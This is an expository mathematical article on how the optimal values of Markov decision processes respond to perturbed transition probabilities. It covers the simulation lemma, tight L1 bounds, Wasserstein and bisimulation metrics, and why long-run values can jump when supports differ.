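# How the optimal values of Markov decision processes change when their transition probabilities are perturbed, and why a shared support matters

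## What is a Markov decision process, and what does it mean to perturb its transition probabilities?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with partly random outcomes. At each step a decision-maker observes the current state, chooses an action and collects a reward. The next state is random, and its probabilities, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The model grew out of operations research in the 1950s and is now used in economics, ecology, engineering and reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards). In most of these applications the transition probabilities have to be estimated, and the estimates are a little wrong. Perturbation theory for MDPs is the study of how much these errors can change the best achievable value. The answer depends on how rewards over time are combined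 into a value and on what counts as a small error.

### States, actions and policies

A finite MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions available in each state, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving from s to s′ under a. For each state and action, the probabilities of the next states sum to 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there.

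The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* gives an example in which a country's technological level is high, medium or low, yielding 10, 6 or 2 billion dollars a year. Each year the country invests 2, 1 or 0.5 billion, and the reward is the yield minus the investment. At the high level, the country stays there with probability 1, 1/2 or 1/4 under the largest, middle and smallest investments respectively, and otherwise drops to medium. At the medium level, it rises to high with probability 3/5 under the largest investment, stays at medium under the middle one, and drops to low with probability 3/5 under the smallest. At the low level, it rises to medium with probability 3/5 under the largest investment and 2/5 under the middle one, and stays at low under the smallest.

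A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history and may be randomised. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic stationary policy assigns one action to each state. The country has three actions in each of three states, so it has 27 deterministic stationary policies and infinitely many policies that use the past. Under a stationary policy, the state follows a Markov chain, which is a random process with fixed transition probabilities. A closed class of this chain is a set of mutually reachable states that the process cannot leave.

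### Scoring an endless stream of rewards

The commonest method is discounting. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies the weight of each further step. The normalised discounted value of a policy π from state s is

v_π(s) = (1 − γ) × E[r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …],

where E is the expectation and rₜ the reward at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights sum to 1, so the value is a weighted average of rewards, and rewards between 0 and 1 give values between 0 and 1. Conventions differ here. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, normalises in this way, while Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, leave the factor out, so that their values run up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. An error bound in their units has to be multiplied by 1 − γ before anyone compares it with a bound on normalised values.

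The optimal value v(s) is the largest value that any policy achieves from s. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of [(1 − γ) r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)],

with the sum running over next states s′. In words, the best value now is the best available combination of today's reward and the average optimal value of tomorrow's state. The equation has exactly one solution, and Neyman's proof is short. Insert two different guesses for v into the right-hand side. If they differ by at most d in every state, the outputs differ by at most γd, because a guess enters only through an average that γ then shrinks. Repeating the operation therefore drives all guesses together. Choosing a maximising action in each state gives a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state at once.

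If γ = 0.9 and the country always invests the most, it earns 8 every year at the high level, so the value there is 8. At the medium level the value x solves x = 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 8 + 0.4x), which gives 7.375, and the same calculation gives about 6.22 at the low level. Making the smallest investment for one year at the high level gives 0.1 × 9.5 + 0.9 × (1/4 × 8 + 3/4 × 7.375), or about 7.73, which is less than 8. Every other one-year deviation also lowers the value, so the policy's values solve the Bellman equation and the policy is optimal. If γ = 0, only the current year counts, and the smallest investment is best at every level.

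Discounting gives more weight to earlier rewards. A decision-maker who cares equally about all steps can instead use the long-run average value, or gain, which is the expected reward per step over an unbounded run. However, the running averages may never converge. Neyman describes a policy that collects rewards of 1 and 0 in alternating blocks of factorially growing length, with an early coin flip deciding which blocks give 1. The expected reward is 1/2 at every step after the flip, but in any single run the average keeps moving back and forth between values near 0 and values near 1. The usual remedy is to score a policy by the lower limit of its running averages. This choice does not affect the optimum in finite MDPs, because some deterministic stationary policy does at least as well as every other policy, even when the others are scored by their upper limits.

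The long-run average value is the limit of the normalised discounted values as γ tends to 1. The factor 1 − γ is needed because the unnormalised values can grow without bound. Neyman proves that a finite MDP has a single deterministic stationary policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1, and that this policy also maximises the long-run average. Such policies are called Blackwell-optimal, after David Blackwell, and *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) treats them as the link between the discounted and average criteria.

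The goal may also be to maximise the probability of ever reaching a given set of target states. This can be expressed as maximising a long-run average reward by making every target state absorbing, meaning that the process never leaves it, and assigning reward 1 to target states and 0 to all others. A run then has average reward 1 if it reaches the target and 0 otherwise, so the expected average reward is the probability of reaching the target. A finite MDP therefore has a stationary, deterministic optimal policy for this goal too.

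### Two models of the same process

Perturbing the transition probabilities means replacing p with another function p′ on the same states and actions, while keeping the rewards and the discount factor fixed. In *Robustness of Solutions in Game Theory*, Saona Urmeneta (2025) studies perturbations in a fixed direction, which can also change the rewards and the discounting. For transitions, he adds ε times the direction to p and requires the results to remain probabilities for all small ε ≥ 0. The direction's entries must therefore sum to zero for each state and action, and none can be negative where p is already zero. For small ε, such a perturbation can make an impossible transition possible, but it cannot remove an existing one. By contrast, when two given models are compared, either may contain transitions that the other lacks.

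The support of a distribution is the set of next states with positive probability. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) defines two MDPs as structurally equivalent if they have the same states and actions and the same support for every state and action. If the country's middle investment preserves the high level with probability 0.48 instead of 0.5, the old and new models are structurally equivalent. If the largest investment preserves it with probability 0.99 instead of 1, the change is smaller, but the models are not structurally equivalent because the new one allows a transition from high to medium that the original ruled out. The distinction matters because discounted values vary continuously with the transition probabilities, while long-run values can jump, as Solan (2000) notes in *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games*.

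Chatterjee considers the assumption of a shared support realistic in many engineering problems, where a designer typically knows which variables a given step may update and needs observation only to estimate the frequencies. This is plausible for a designed system, but less obviously so for a model built entirely from data, because a rare transition may never have occurred in the sample.

The literature uses several measures of the distance between two models:

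- The L1 error, ε_T, adds up the absolute differences |p(s′ | s, a) − p′(s′ | s, a)| over all next states, and takes the largest such sum over states and actions.
- The absolute distance, d_A, is the largest single difference |p(s′ | s, a) − p′(s′ | s, a)|.
- The ratio distance, d_R, divides the larger of two corresponding positive probabilities by the smaller, takes the largest such quotient in the whole model, and subtracts 1. It is infinite if the supports differ.

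Some authors use total variation, which is half the L1 error between two distributions and equals the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event. The L1 error is at least 2d_A, because any change in one next state's probability must be offset by opposite changes in the others, and at most d_A times the number of states.

These measures can disagree badly, as a few pairs of distributions show.

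| Old and new distribution | L1 error | Absolute distance | Ratio distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.001, 0.999) and (0.002, 0.998) | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1 |
| (0, 1) and (0.001, 0.999) | 0.002 | 0.001 | infinite |
| (0.4, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 next states at 0.001 each; half rise and half fall by 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1 |

In the top row, a probability moves from 0.001 to 0.002. The absolute change is negligible for most purposes, but the event becomes twice as frequent, which is noticeable over thousands of steps. Moving from 0.4 to 0.5 is a hundred times larger in absolute terms, but makes the event only 25% more frequent. In the bottom row, the absolute distance is small but the L1 error is large, because no single probability moves by more than 0.0005 and yet a quarter of the total probability moves to different outcomes. A small absolute distance can occur with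 a large ratio distance only when some positive probability is small, so it is useful to have a symbol, η, for the smallest positive transition probability in a model. In the country example, η is 1/4.

The ratio distance does not obey the triangle inequality, under which a direct route is never longer than a detour. Chatterjee shows this with an example from a 2003 paper by Solan. The example has two states and three Markov chains, which move to the first state with probability ε, 2ε and 5ε respectively, whatever the current state. For ε below 1/7, the ratios of these probabilities are the largest and so determine the distances. The distance from the ε chain to the 2ε chain is 2 − 1 = 1, and from the 2ε chain to the 5ε chain it is 5/2 − 1 = 3/2. These add up to 5/2, but the direct distance from the ε chain to the 5ε chain is 5 − 1 = 4, because the ratios multiply (2 × 5/2 = 5). An analyst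 who revises a model several times should multiply the factors 1 + d_R, because adding the separate distances can understate the total drift.

### A three-state example

A small example shows most of what can happen under perturbation. The process has a starting state s and two absorbing states, G (good) and B (bad). From s it moves to G with probability p_G and to B with probability p_B, and otherwise stays in s. The reward is 1 at every step in G and 0 in B and s. For now, each state has only one action, so the process is a Markov chain. G and B each form a closed class.

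The normalised value of G is 1 and that of B is 0. With no immediate reward at s, the Bellman equation there reads

v(s) = γ [p_G × 1 + p_B × 0 + (1 − p_G − p_B) v(s)].

Collecting the terms in v(s) on the left and dividing gives

v(s) = γ p_G / (1 − γ(1 − p_G − p_B)).

The probability h of ever reaching G satisfies a similar equation without the discount factor: h = p_G + (1 − p_G − p_B) h. As long as p_G and p_B are not both zero,

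h = p_G / (p_G + p_B).

If both are zero, the process never leaves s, so {s} is a closed class and h = 0. The discounted formula tends to h as γ tends to 1, because h is also the long-run average value at s. Both expressions are ratios of polynomials in the transition probabilities, and Neyman shows that the discounted value of any stationary policy in a finite MDP is also such a ratio.

Now suppose the old model has p_G = 0.002 and p_B = 0.001, and the new one has 0.001 for both. The absolute distance is 0.001 and the ratio distance is 1. At γ = 0.9, the value at s falls from about 0.018 to about 0.009. Both values are small because the first twenty steps account for almost nine tenths of the discount weight, and the process usually spends all of them in s. At γ = 0.999, the value falls from 0.50 to 0.33. The probability of eventually reaching G falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

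### Which change is at issue?

"The effect of the perturbation" becomes ambiguous when there is a choice of actions at s, because the perturbation can change which policy is optimal. For example, we can add a second action at s, called wait, which keeps the process in s and gives a reward of 0.55 per step. We score policies by their long-run average reward. In the old model, gambling on G averages 2/3 and waiting averages 0.55, so gambling is optimal. In the new model, gambling averages only 1/2, so waiting is better.

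When the transition probabilities are perturbed, the value of a fixed policy can change. The value of the gamble changes by 1/6, or about 0.167, while the value of waiting stays the same. Fixing a stationary policy turns each model into a Markov chain, and Chatterjee notes that if the policy is the same in both models, the absolute and ratio distances between the chains are no larger than those between the original models.

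If the decision-maker can choose the best policy in each model, the optimal value falls from 0.667 to 0.55, a change of about 0.117. The drop would be larger if the decision-maker could not switch policies. Csáji and Monostori (2008) study this change for discounted values in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*.

Suppose the old model is an estimate and the new model is the real process. Someone who follows a policy computed from the old model loses the difference between the new model's optimal value and what the policy earns there. Mastin and Jaillet analyse this situation. In the example, the gamble earns 0.5 and waiting would have earned 0.55, so the loss is 0.05. The loss can be zero even when the optimal value changes a lot, if the old policy is still optimal. It can also be positive when the optimal value doesn't change. If waiting earned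 2/3 in both models, both actions would be optimal in the old model, but someone who had chosen the gamble would lose 1/6 in the new one.

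## How far can discounted values move when the transition probabilities are close?

Small errors in the transition probabilities cause small changes in discounted values, but the multiplier between the two grows quickly as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The basic result is the simulation lemma, which bounds the difference between a policy's values in two models of the same process. Most authors state it for unnormalised values, written V below. These lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reward error, ε_R, is the largest difference between the two models' rewards for the same state and action.

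### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh proved the original version in 2002, for a learning algorithm that builds a partial model of an unknown MDP while exploring it. They needed to know how accurate the model had to be before the algorithm could use it to evaluate policies. Their condition requires every transition probability and every reward in the model to be within α of its true value. Let N be the number of states, T a number of steps after which the remaining discounted rewards are negligible (roughly 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithm), and G the largest return possible in T steps. Then an α of order (ε/(NTG))² guarantees that the model gives every policy's value to within ε.

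The proof treats rare transitions separately. A transition is small if its probability is at most β. In T steps, a run takes at least one small transition with probability at most βNT, so these runs contribute little to the value in either model. On all other runs, every transition has a probability above β, so an absolute error of α is a relative error of at most α/β, and the probability of a whole run changes by a factor between (1 − α/β)^T and (1 + α/β)^T. Setting β = √α keeps both errors small. This works because discounting limits the number of steps that matter, which makes the rare transitions negligible.

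Later authors found a shorter argument, which starts from the Bellman equation and measures the transition error by ε_T, the L1 error. Fix a policy. Let R(s) be its expected immediate reward in state s, and let (PV)(s) be the average of V over the states that may follow s. The policy's values in the two models satisfy V = R + γPV and V′ = R′ + γP′V′. Subtracting one equation from the other, and adding and subtracting γP′V, gives

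V − V′ = (R − R′) + γ(P − P′)V + γP′(V − V′).

Let Δ be the largest absolute difference between V and V′ in any state. The reward term is at most ε_R. The last term is at most γΔ, because P′ only takes averages. For the middle term, note that the entries in each row of P − P′ sum to zero, so subtracting a constant from V leaves (P − P′)V unchanged. V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and subtracting the midpoint of this range leaves numbers no larger than 1/(2(1 − γ)) in absolute size. The middle term is therefore at most γε_T/(2(1 − γ)). Altogether

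Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives the simulation lemma:

Δ ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The transition term contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice, once because misplacing a unit of probability can change the value by as much as the total future reward, and again because the misplacement can happen at every step. If every entry is within α of its true value, the L1 error is at most Nα, so the newer lemma requires α to be of order ε(1 − γ)²/N. Kearns and Singh require α to be roughly the square of that, which is much stricter.

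The lemma concerns a fixed policy, but it extends to optimal values in two lines. Write B for the bound, π for an optimal policy in the first model and π′ for an optimal policy in the second. An asterisk marks optimal values. Then, in every state,

V* = V_π ≤ V′_π + B ≤ V′* + B,

V′* = V′_π′ ≤ V_π′ + B ≤ V* + B.

So the optimal values also differ by at most B, even if the two optimal policies have nothing in common. The argument needs a bound that holds for every policy, because nobody knows in advance which policies will be optimal. (The loss from following π′ in the first model is a different quantity, for which the same reasoning gives up to 2B.)

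Csáji and Monostori bound the difference in optimal values directly, by γε_T/(1 − γ)² times the largest absolute reward. Applied as is to rewards between 0 and 1, this is twice the simulation lemma's bound. Subtracting 1/2 from every reward removes the factor of two, because it halves the largest absolute reward and shifts the values in both models equally. Their bound improves on one from 1998 that used the number of states times the largest error in any single transition probability. For example, if the models differ only in one state and action, where the first moves to one state for certain and the second to another, the L1 error is 2, while the older measure equals the number of states.

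Some dependence on the number of states is unavoidable when error is measured entry by entry, as it is in the older bound. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) give an example in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, which studies how to shrink a large MDP by merging similar states. A decision-maker chooses between two actions that lead to two different states. From the first state, the process moves with equal probability to any of n states, all of which lead to the maximum reward for ever. From the second, it moves with equal probability to any of n other states, all of which lead to a reward of 0 for ever. The two distributions never differ by more than 1/n in any entry, so a model with a tolerance of 1/n can treat the two states as the same, and a planner who uses it may choose the worthless action. The L1 error between the distributions is 2, the largest possible, and Even-Dar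 and Mansour show that a small L1 error rules out such failures. Kearns and Singh's entry-by-entry lemma is still correct, since their α shrinks as the number of states grows.

### Counting misplaced probability only once

At γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.02, the simulation lemma allows an error of 99 in values that cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced this weakness to the recursion in the proof. Each use of the recursion adds ε_T/2 of the total probability to the amount counted as misplaced, even though part of that total was already misplaced at earlier steps. After t steps the count is tε_T/2, which for ε_T = 0.02 exceeds the total probability of 1 after 100 steps and keeps growing. Multiplying tε_T/2 by γ^t and summing over all t gives exactly the transition term of the lemma.

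Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two models' state distributions. The overlap of distributions p and p′ is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It equals 1 minus half their L1 distance. Because p and p′ both sum to 1, the total amount by which p exceeds p′ in some states equals the total amount by which p′ exceeds p in others. Each total is therefore half the L1 distance, and subtracting p's excess from 1 gives the overlap.

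If both models start in the same state and follow the same policy, their overlap at step 0 is 1. Suppose that at step t the models share an amount m(s) of probability in state s. In the next step, both models send at least m(s) times the smaller of P(s, u) and P′(s, u) from s to each state u. The two next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε_T/2, so summing over u leaves at least (1 − ε_T/2)m(s) shared. This holds for every s, so each step keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the total overlap, and after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. In the example with ε_T = 0.02, at least 36.6% of the probability is still shared after 100 steps, whereas under the recursion none of it would count as shared by then.

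The value bound follows by considering the rewards at each step. Assume that V is the larger of the two values. Shared probability earns at most ε_R more in the first model than in the second. Probability that is not shared earns at most 1 in the first model and at least 0 in the second. If the overlap at step t is m, the expected rewards at that step therefore differ by at most (1 − m) + ε_R m, or 1 − (1 − ε_R)m. Substituting the lower limit for m, weighting by γ^t and summing gives

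|V − V′| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

Because this also holds for every policy, the two-line argument extends it to optimal values.

When the two processes have the same rewards, both bounds can be written in terms of k = γε_T/(2(1 − γ)). For normalised values, the simulation lemma gives a bound of k, and Lobel and Parr's bound simplifies to k/(1 + k). The two are almost equal for small k, and Lobel and Parr note that the simulation lemma's bound is the best linear approximation to theirs near zero error. As k increases, the simulation lemma's bound grows without limit, while Lobel and Parr's stays below 1. The table gives both bounds for γ = 0.99, where the largest possible value is 100.

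| L1 error | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.002 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.2 | 990 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 9,900 | 99 |

The sharper bound is much better than the other only where the guarantee is already poor. At γ = 0.99, estimating the value to within 1% of its range requires an L1 error of at most about 0.0002 under either bound. The sharper bound is still useful because it shows that no better proof could remove this requirement without further assumptions.

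It shows this with two models. The first has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0, and the process never leaves the state it starts in. The value of the good state is 1/(1 − γ). In the second model, the good state's reward is 1 − ε_R, and at each step the process moves from the good state to the bad one with probability ε_T/2. The value of the good state is then (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)), so the difference between the two values equals the bound. Each state has only one action, so the bound is tight for optimal values too.

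In this worst case, the second model contains a transition that the first one lacks, so their supports differ and the ratio distance is infinite. Requiring the supports to match would not help much by itself. If the first model left the good state with probability one in a billion, the two models would be structurally equivalent, but their values at γ = 0.99 would be almost the same as in the worst case. A useful restriction would also have to exclude such tiny probabilities or limit their proportional change.

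Lobel and Parr also interpret the transition error as a change in the discount factor. Discounting by γ is equivalent to ending the process with probability 1 − γ at each step, with no rewards afterwards. The new transition to the bad state is another way for rewards to stop. With matching rewards, the good state in the second model has the same value as it would in the first if the discount factor were reduced from γ to γ(1 − ε_T/2). For γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.02, the discount factor falls to 0.9801 and the value falls from 100 to about 50.3, a drop of 49.7. Csáji and Monostori's separate bound for changes in the discount factor also gives 49.7 for these two discount factors.

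The same L1 error can therefore change the normalised value more when the discount factor is closer to 1. For ε_T = 0.02, the largest possible change is about 8% of the value's range at γ = 0.9, 50% at γ = 0.99 and 91% at γ = 0.999. As γ tends to 1, the largest possible change tends to the full range for every positive ε_T.

### Where the misplaced probability goes

These bounds allow for the possibility that misplaced probability moves from the best state to the worst. Often it moves between states that are about equally good, and then much less happens. The equation behind the simulation lemma already contains this information. If the rewards agree, solving it for V − V′ gives

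V − V′ = γ(I − γP′)⁻¹(P − P′)V,

where I is the identity matrix. Jamieson teaches this identity, in a form for the values of actions, as the simulation lemma itself in a course at the University of Washington. The matrix (I − γP′)⁻¹ is the sum I + γP′ + γ²P′² + …, which counts discounted visits to each state in the second model. The value error is therefore a total over states: the discounted number of visits to a state, multiplied by the local error (P − P′)V there. The local error compares the average future value under the two next-state distributions. It is zero if the misplaced probability only moves between states of equal value.

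Optimal values have a similar bound. Let w be the largest absolute value, over states and actions, of Σ (p(u | s, a) − p′(u | s, a)) V*(u), with the sum running over next states u. Two maxima differ by at most the largest difference between the things being maximised, so subtracting the two models' Bellman equations gives

|V* − V′*| ≤ γw/(1 − γ).

Only one model's optimal values appear in w, which is convenient when that model is the one already solved.

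In the example of the country that invests in its technological level, γ = 0.9 and the normalised optimal values are 8, 7.375 and about 6.22 at the high, medium and low levels. The largest investment at the high level originally preserves that level with probability 1. If this probability falls to 0.99 and the missing 0.01 goes to the medium level, w is 0.01 × (8 − 7.375), or 0.00625, and the bound is 0.056. The high level's value actually drops by 0.055. If the missing probability goes to the low level instead, the bound is 0.160 and the drop is 0.156, nearly three times as large, although the L1 error is 0.02 in both cases. Lobel and Parr's bound, scaled to this example's rewards of 0 to 9.5, is 0.78.

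Values can be nearly equal even when the supports are disjoint. For example, suppose a process starts in state s, with reward 0, and moves immediately to one of two absorbing states, x with reward 0.70 per step or y with reward 0.71 per step. The process always moves to x in the first model and to y in the second. The models share no possible next state from s, so the L1 error there is 2. At γ = 0.99 the values at s are 69.3 and 70.29, a difference of 0.99, while Lobel and Parr's bound is 99.

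To use w directly, one has to know V* and evaluate the sum. Müller (1996), in *How Does the Solution of a Markov Decision Process Depend on the Transition Probabilities?*, gave a general way to bound it with less information. His method pairs a distance between probability distributions with a matching measure of how much a function varies. The product of the two is an upper limit on the difference between the function's averages under the two distributions. Several familiar distances fit this scheme:

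| Distance between distributions | Matching measure of V |
|---|---|
| Total variation (half the L1 error) | Largest value minus smallest value |
| Kolmogorov distance (largest gap between cumulative distribution functions) | Total of all rises and falls of V along the line |
| Wasserstein distance | Lipschitz constant |

The Wasserstein distance, which Müller calls the Kantorovich metric, requires a distance between states. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. The Lipschitz constant of V is the largest change in V per unit of distance between states. If V* has Lipschitz constant L and the two models' next-state distributions are never more than W apart in Wasserstein distance, then w is at most LW, and the optimal values differ by at most γLW/(1 − γ).

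Müller applied his method to a shop that orders stock under uncertain demand. The shop pays a fixed cost for each order, plus one unit cost for unsold stock and another for unmet demand. He showed that the optimal cost is Lipschitz in the stock level despite the fixed ordering cost. If c is the larger of the two unit costs, his recursion implies that over a long horizon the optimal cost changes by at most c/(1 − γ)² times the Wasserstein distance between the demand distributions. A demand forecast that is always one unit too high has a Wasserstein error of 1. Its total variation error can be anything up to the maximum of 1, which it reaches when demand is certain.

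Müller obtained a better bound for a searcher who pays to see random offers one at a time and may stop at any point and take the best so far. Raising the best offer so far by one pound raises the optimal value by at most one pound, however long the search goes on, so the value function's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The optimal value therefore changes by at most γ/(1 − γ) times the Wasserstein distance between the offer distributions, a bound with one factor of 1/(1 − γ) instead of two. (Müller's own result uses a finer distance that is never larger.) He also showed that, in this problem, offers that are higher or more spread out, in a sense he makes precise, never lower the optimal value, because the searcher can ignore the bad ones. A decision-maker who can place the true distribution between a pessimistic and an optimistic one in this ordering can therefore bound the optimal value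 from below and above by solving the problem for each.

A bound of this kind is only as good as the Lipschitz constant. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) gives a formula for it, which also covers infinitely many states. Let K be the most by which a step can stretch distances: if two states are a distance d apart and the decision-maker takes the same action in both, the next-state distributions are at most Kd apart in Wasserstein distance. If the rewards have Lipschitz constant r and γK is below 1, the optimal value has Lipschitz constant at most r/(1 − γK). The optimal values of two models then differ by at most

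γrW/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies the same question for a process with a single action and finds that the bound is tight when transitions are deterministic and linear and the reward is linear. For example, if a position x on the line moves to Kx at each step in one model and to Kx + W in the other, with reward rx, then the positions differ by W(1 + K + … + K^(t−1)) after t steps. The discounted sum of the resulting reward differences equals the bound. The rewards need no upper limit here, whereas all the L1 bounds depend on one.

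If γK is 1 or more, the formula does not apply, and the optimal value may not have a finite Lipschitz constant. For example, let a process on the interval from 0 to 1 double its position at each step until it reaches 1, where it stays, and let the reward equal the position. From 0 it never moves, so the value of 0 is 0. From 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, it reaches 1 in twenty steps, and at γ = 0.9 the normalised value is about 0.14. A model that misplaces the process by a millionth can therefore get the value wrong by about 0.14. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) notes that this kind of failure is possible and shows that a planner can avoid it by maximising the value under the worst transition law within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the model. Under fairly mild conditions, the resulting value function is Lipschitz on every bounded region for any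 positive distance, however small.

### Letting the MDP define the distance

The Wasserstein bound requires a distance between states but doesn't specify one. In an inventory problem, the difference in the number of units in stock is the obvious choice, but many MDPs have no natural distance. Bisimulation metrics derive one from the rewards and transitions.

Two states of an MDP are bisimilar if, for every action, they have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group of mutually bisimilar states. Bisimilar states have equal optimal values, and merging them loses nothing. But the definition requires exact equality, so a small error in an estimated probability can make bisimilar states appear not to be. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced this yes-or-no relation with a distance that is zero exactly for bisimilar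 states and varies smoothly with the rewards and probabilities. They started from the Bellman equation, which shows that the optimal values of two states differ by at most the maximum, over actions, of the difference in reward plus γ times a term of the form (P − P′)V*. They then replaced this term with a Wasserstein distance.

Ferns and colleagues compared states within one MDP. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extended the idea to two MDPs with the same actions but possibly different states. For a state s of the first and a state u of the second, their distance satisfies

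d(s, u) = max over a of [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(u, a)| + γ W_d(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | u, a)) ],

where W_d is the Wasserstein distance with d itself as the cost of moving probability from one state to another. The definition is circular, but it has a solution. One starts with d = 0 everywhere, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the new d and repeats. The error shrinks by a factor γ each time.

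The main theorem is that the optimal value of s in the first MDP and that of u in the second differ by at most d(s, u). The proof follows the same repeated computation. Values start at 0 in both MDPs, and each round applies each MDP's Bellman equation once. Suppose that after n rounds the values of every pair of states differ by at most the distance computed for that pair in round n. Any plan for transporting the first next-state distribution onto the second pairs up small amounts of probability, and within each pair the values differ by at most the distance between the two states. The average future values therefore differ by at most the plan's average distance. This holds for every plan, so they differ by at most the smallest such average, W_d. Adding the reward difference, discounting and maximising over actions gives the same statement for round n + 1.

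In the example with disjoint supports, the distance between x and y is the discounted sum of a 0.01 reward difference at every step. This is 0.01/(1 − γ), or 1 when γ = 0.99. All the probability at s must move from x to y, so the distance between the two versions of s is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, which equals the difference between their values.

The L1 bounds also follow from the metric. When both MDPs have the same states, one possible transport plan leaves the shared probability in place and moves only the rest, at the highest possible transport cost. Tao and colleagues use this plan to bound the distance between the two versions of a state. For rewards between 0 and 1, their result is the ordinary simulation lemma. Their derivation replaces a factor of 1 minus the total variation distance with 1. Keeping that factor gives Lobel and Parr's bound, including its constants. The tight L1 bound is therefore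 the bisimulation bound we get when we know nothing about the values of the states involved.

Unlike the ratio distance, the generalised metric obeys a triangle inequality across MDPs. An analyst who revises a model several times can add up the distances between successive versions, and the total bounds the change in optimal value from the first to the last. In a follow-up, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) dropped the requirement that the MDPs have the same actions. They compare each action in one MDP with the closest action in the other, in both directions, and take the largest mismatch. Two models that differ only in the names of their actions then have distance zero.

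These sharper comparisons take a lot of computation because Ferns and colleagues solve a transport problem for every pair of states and every action in every round. They also tried a version based on total variation, which ran between 100 and 10,000 times faster on a grid of 25 cells. At γ = 0.9, it was nearly useless for merging similar cells, because as they relaxed the tolerance, they went abruptly from merging almost none of the cells to merging all of them. For two fully known MDPs of moderate size, it is usually easier to solve both and compare the optimal values directly. The metric is more useful for deciding which states to merge or how to match the states of one problem with those of another. If the true transition probabilities are unknown, the decision-maker cannot compute the exact distance to the true process and has to use an upper limit on the L1 or Wasserstein error.

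## Why can long-run values jump when a new transition appears?

Discounting limits how many steps matter, so a small enough error in the transition probabilities has little effect on the discounted value. The long-run average value depends on steps arbitrarily far in the future. A transition that occurs once in a million steps is unlikely to occur within a hundred steps but almost certain to occur within a billion, so adding it to a model can change the average completely.

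Solan illustrates this jump with two states and no choice of actions. State s has reward 0 and state t has reward 1. In the original model the process never leaves the state it starts in, so the long-run value of s is 0. In the nth perturbed model it moves from s to t with probability 1/n at each step and never returns. It eventually reaches t with probability 1, and the finite time it spends in s does not affect the long-run average, so the value of s is 1. The value is 1 for every n, even though the perturbed models converge to the original one. Chatterjee uses the same example, with the goal of visiting t infinitely often, to show that continuity can fail without a shared support even when there are no decisions.

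### Rare exits and patient decision-makers

The three-state example with states s, G and B behaves like Solan's if p_B = 0 and p_G = ε. Its normalised discounted value at s is then

v(s) = γε / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) = x/(1 + x), where x = γε/(1 − γ).

Without the exit the value is 0, so the value with the exit is also the size of the change, and it equals Lobel and Parr's tight bound. The table shows this value for several exit probabilities.

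| Exit probability ε | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99999 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.0000009 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each discounted column, the values fall smoothly to 0 as ε tends to 0. In each row with positive ε, they rise to 1 as γ tends to 1. The limit is therefore 0 if we take ε to 0 first and then γ to 1, and 1 if we reverse the order.

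The value v(s) depends on how large ε is compared with 1 − γ. If we again treat discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends at each step, v(s) is the probability that the process reaches G before it ends. Leaving s takes 1/ε steps on average, and the process ends after about 1/(1 − γ) steps. At ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.999, both are 1,000 steps, and v(s) is about one half.

*Occupation measures arising in finite stochastic games* (Jaffuel and Oliu-Barton, 2013) studies what happens when a transition probability and 1 − γ shrink together. In one example, the process switches between two states, in either direction, with probability (1 − γ)^a. As γ tends to 1, the discounted share of time in the starting state tends to 1/2 if a is below 1, to 2/3 if a = 1, and to 1 if a is above 1. In the one-way example, setting ε = c(1 − γ) gives a limit of c/(1 + c), which can be any number between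 0 and 1, depending on c.

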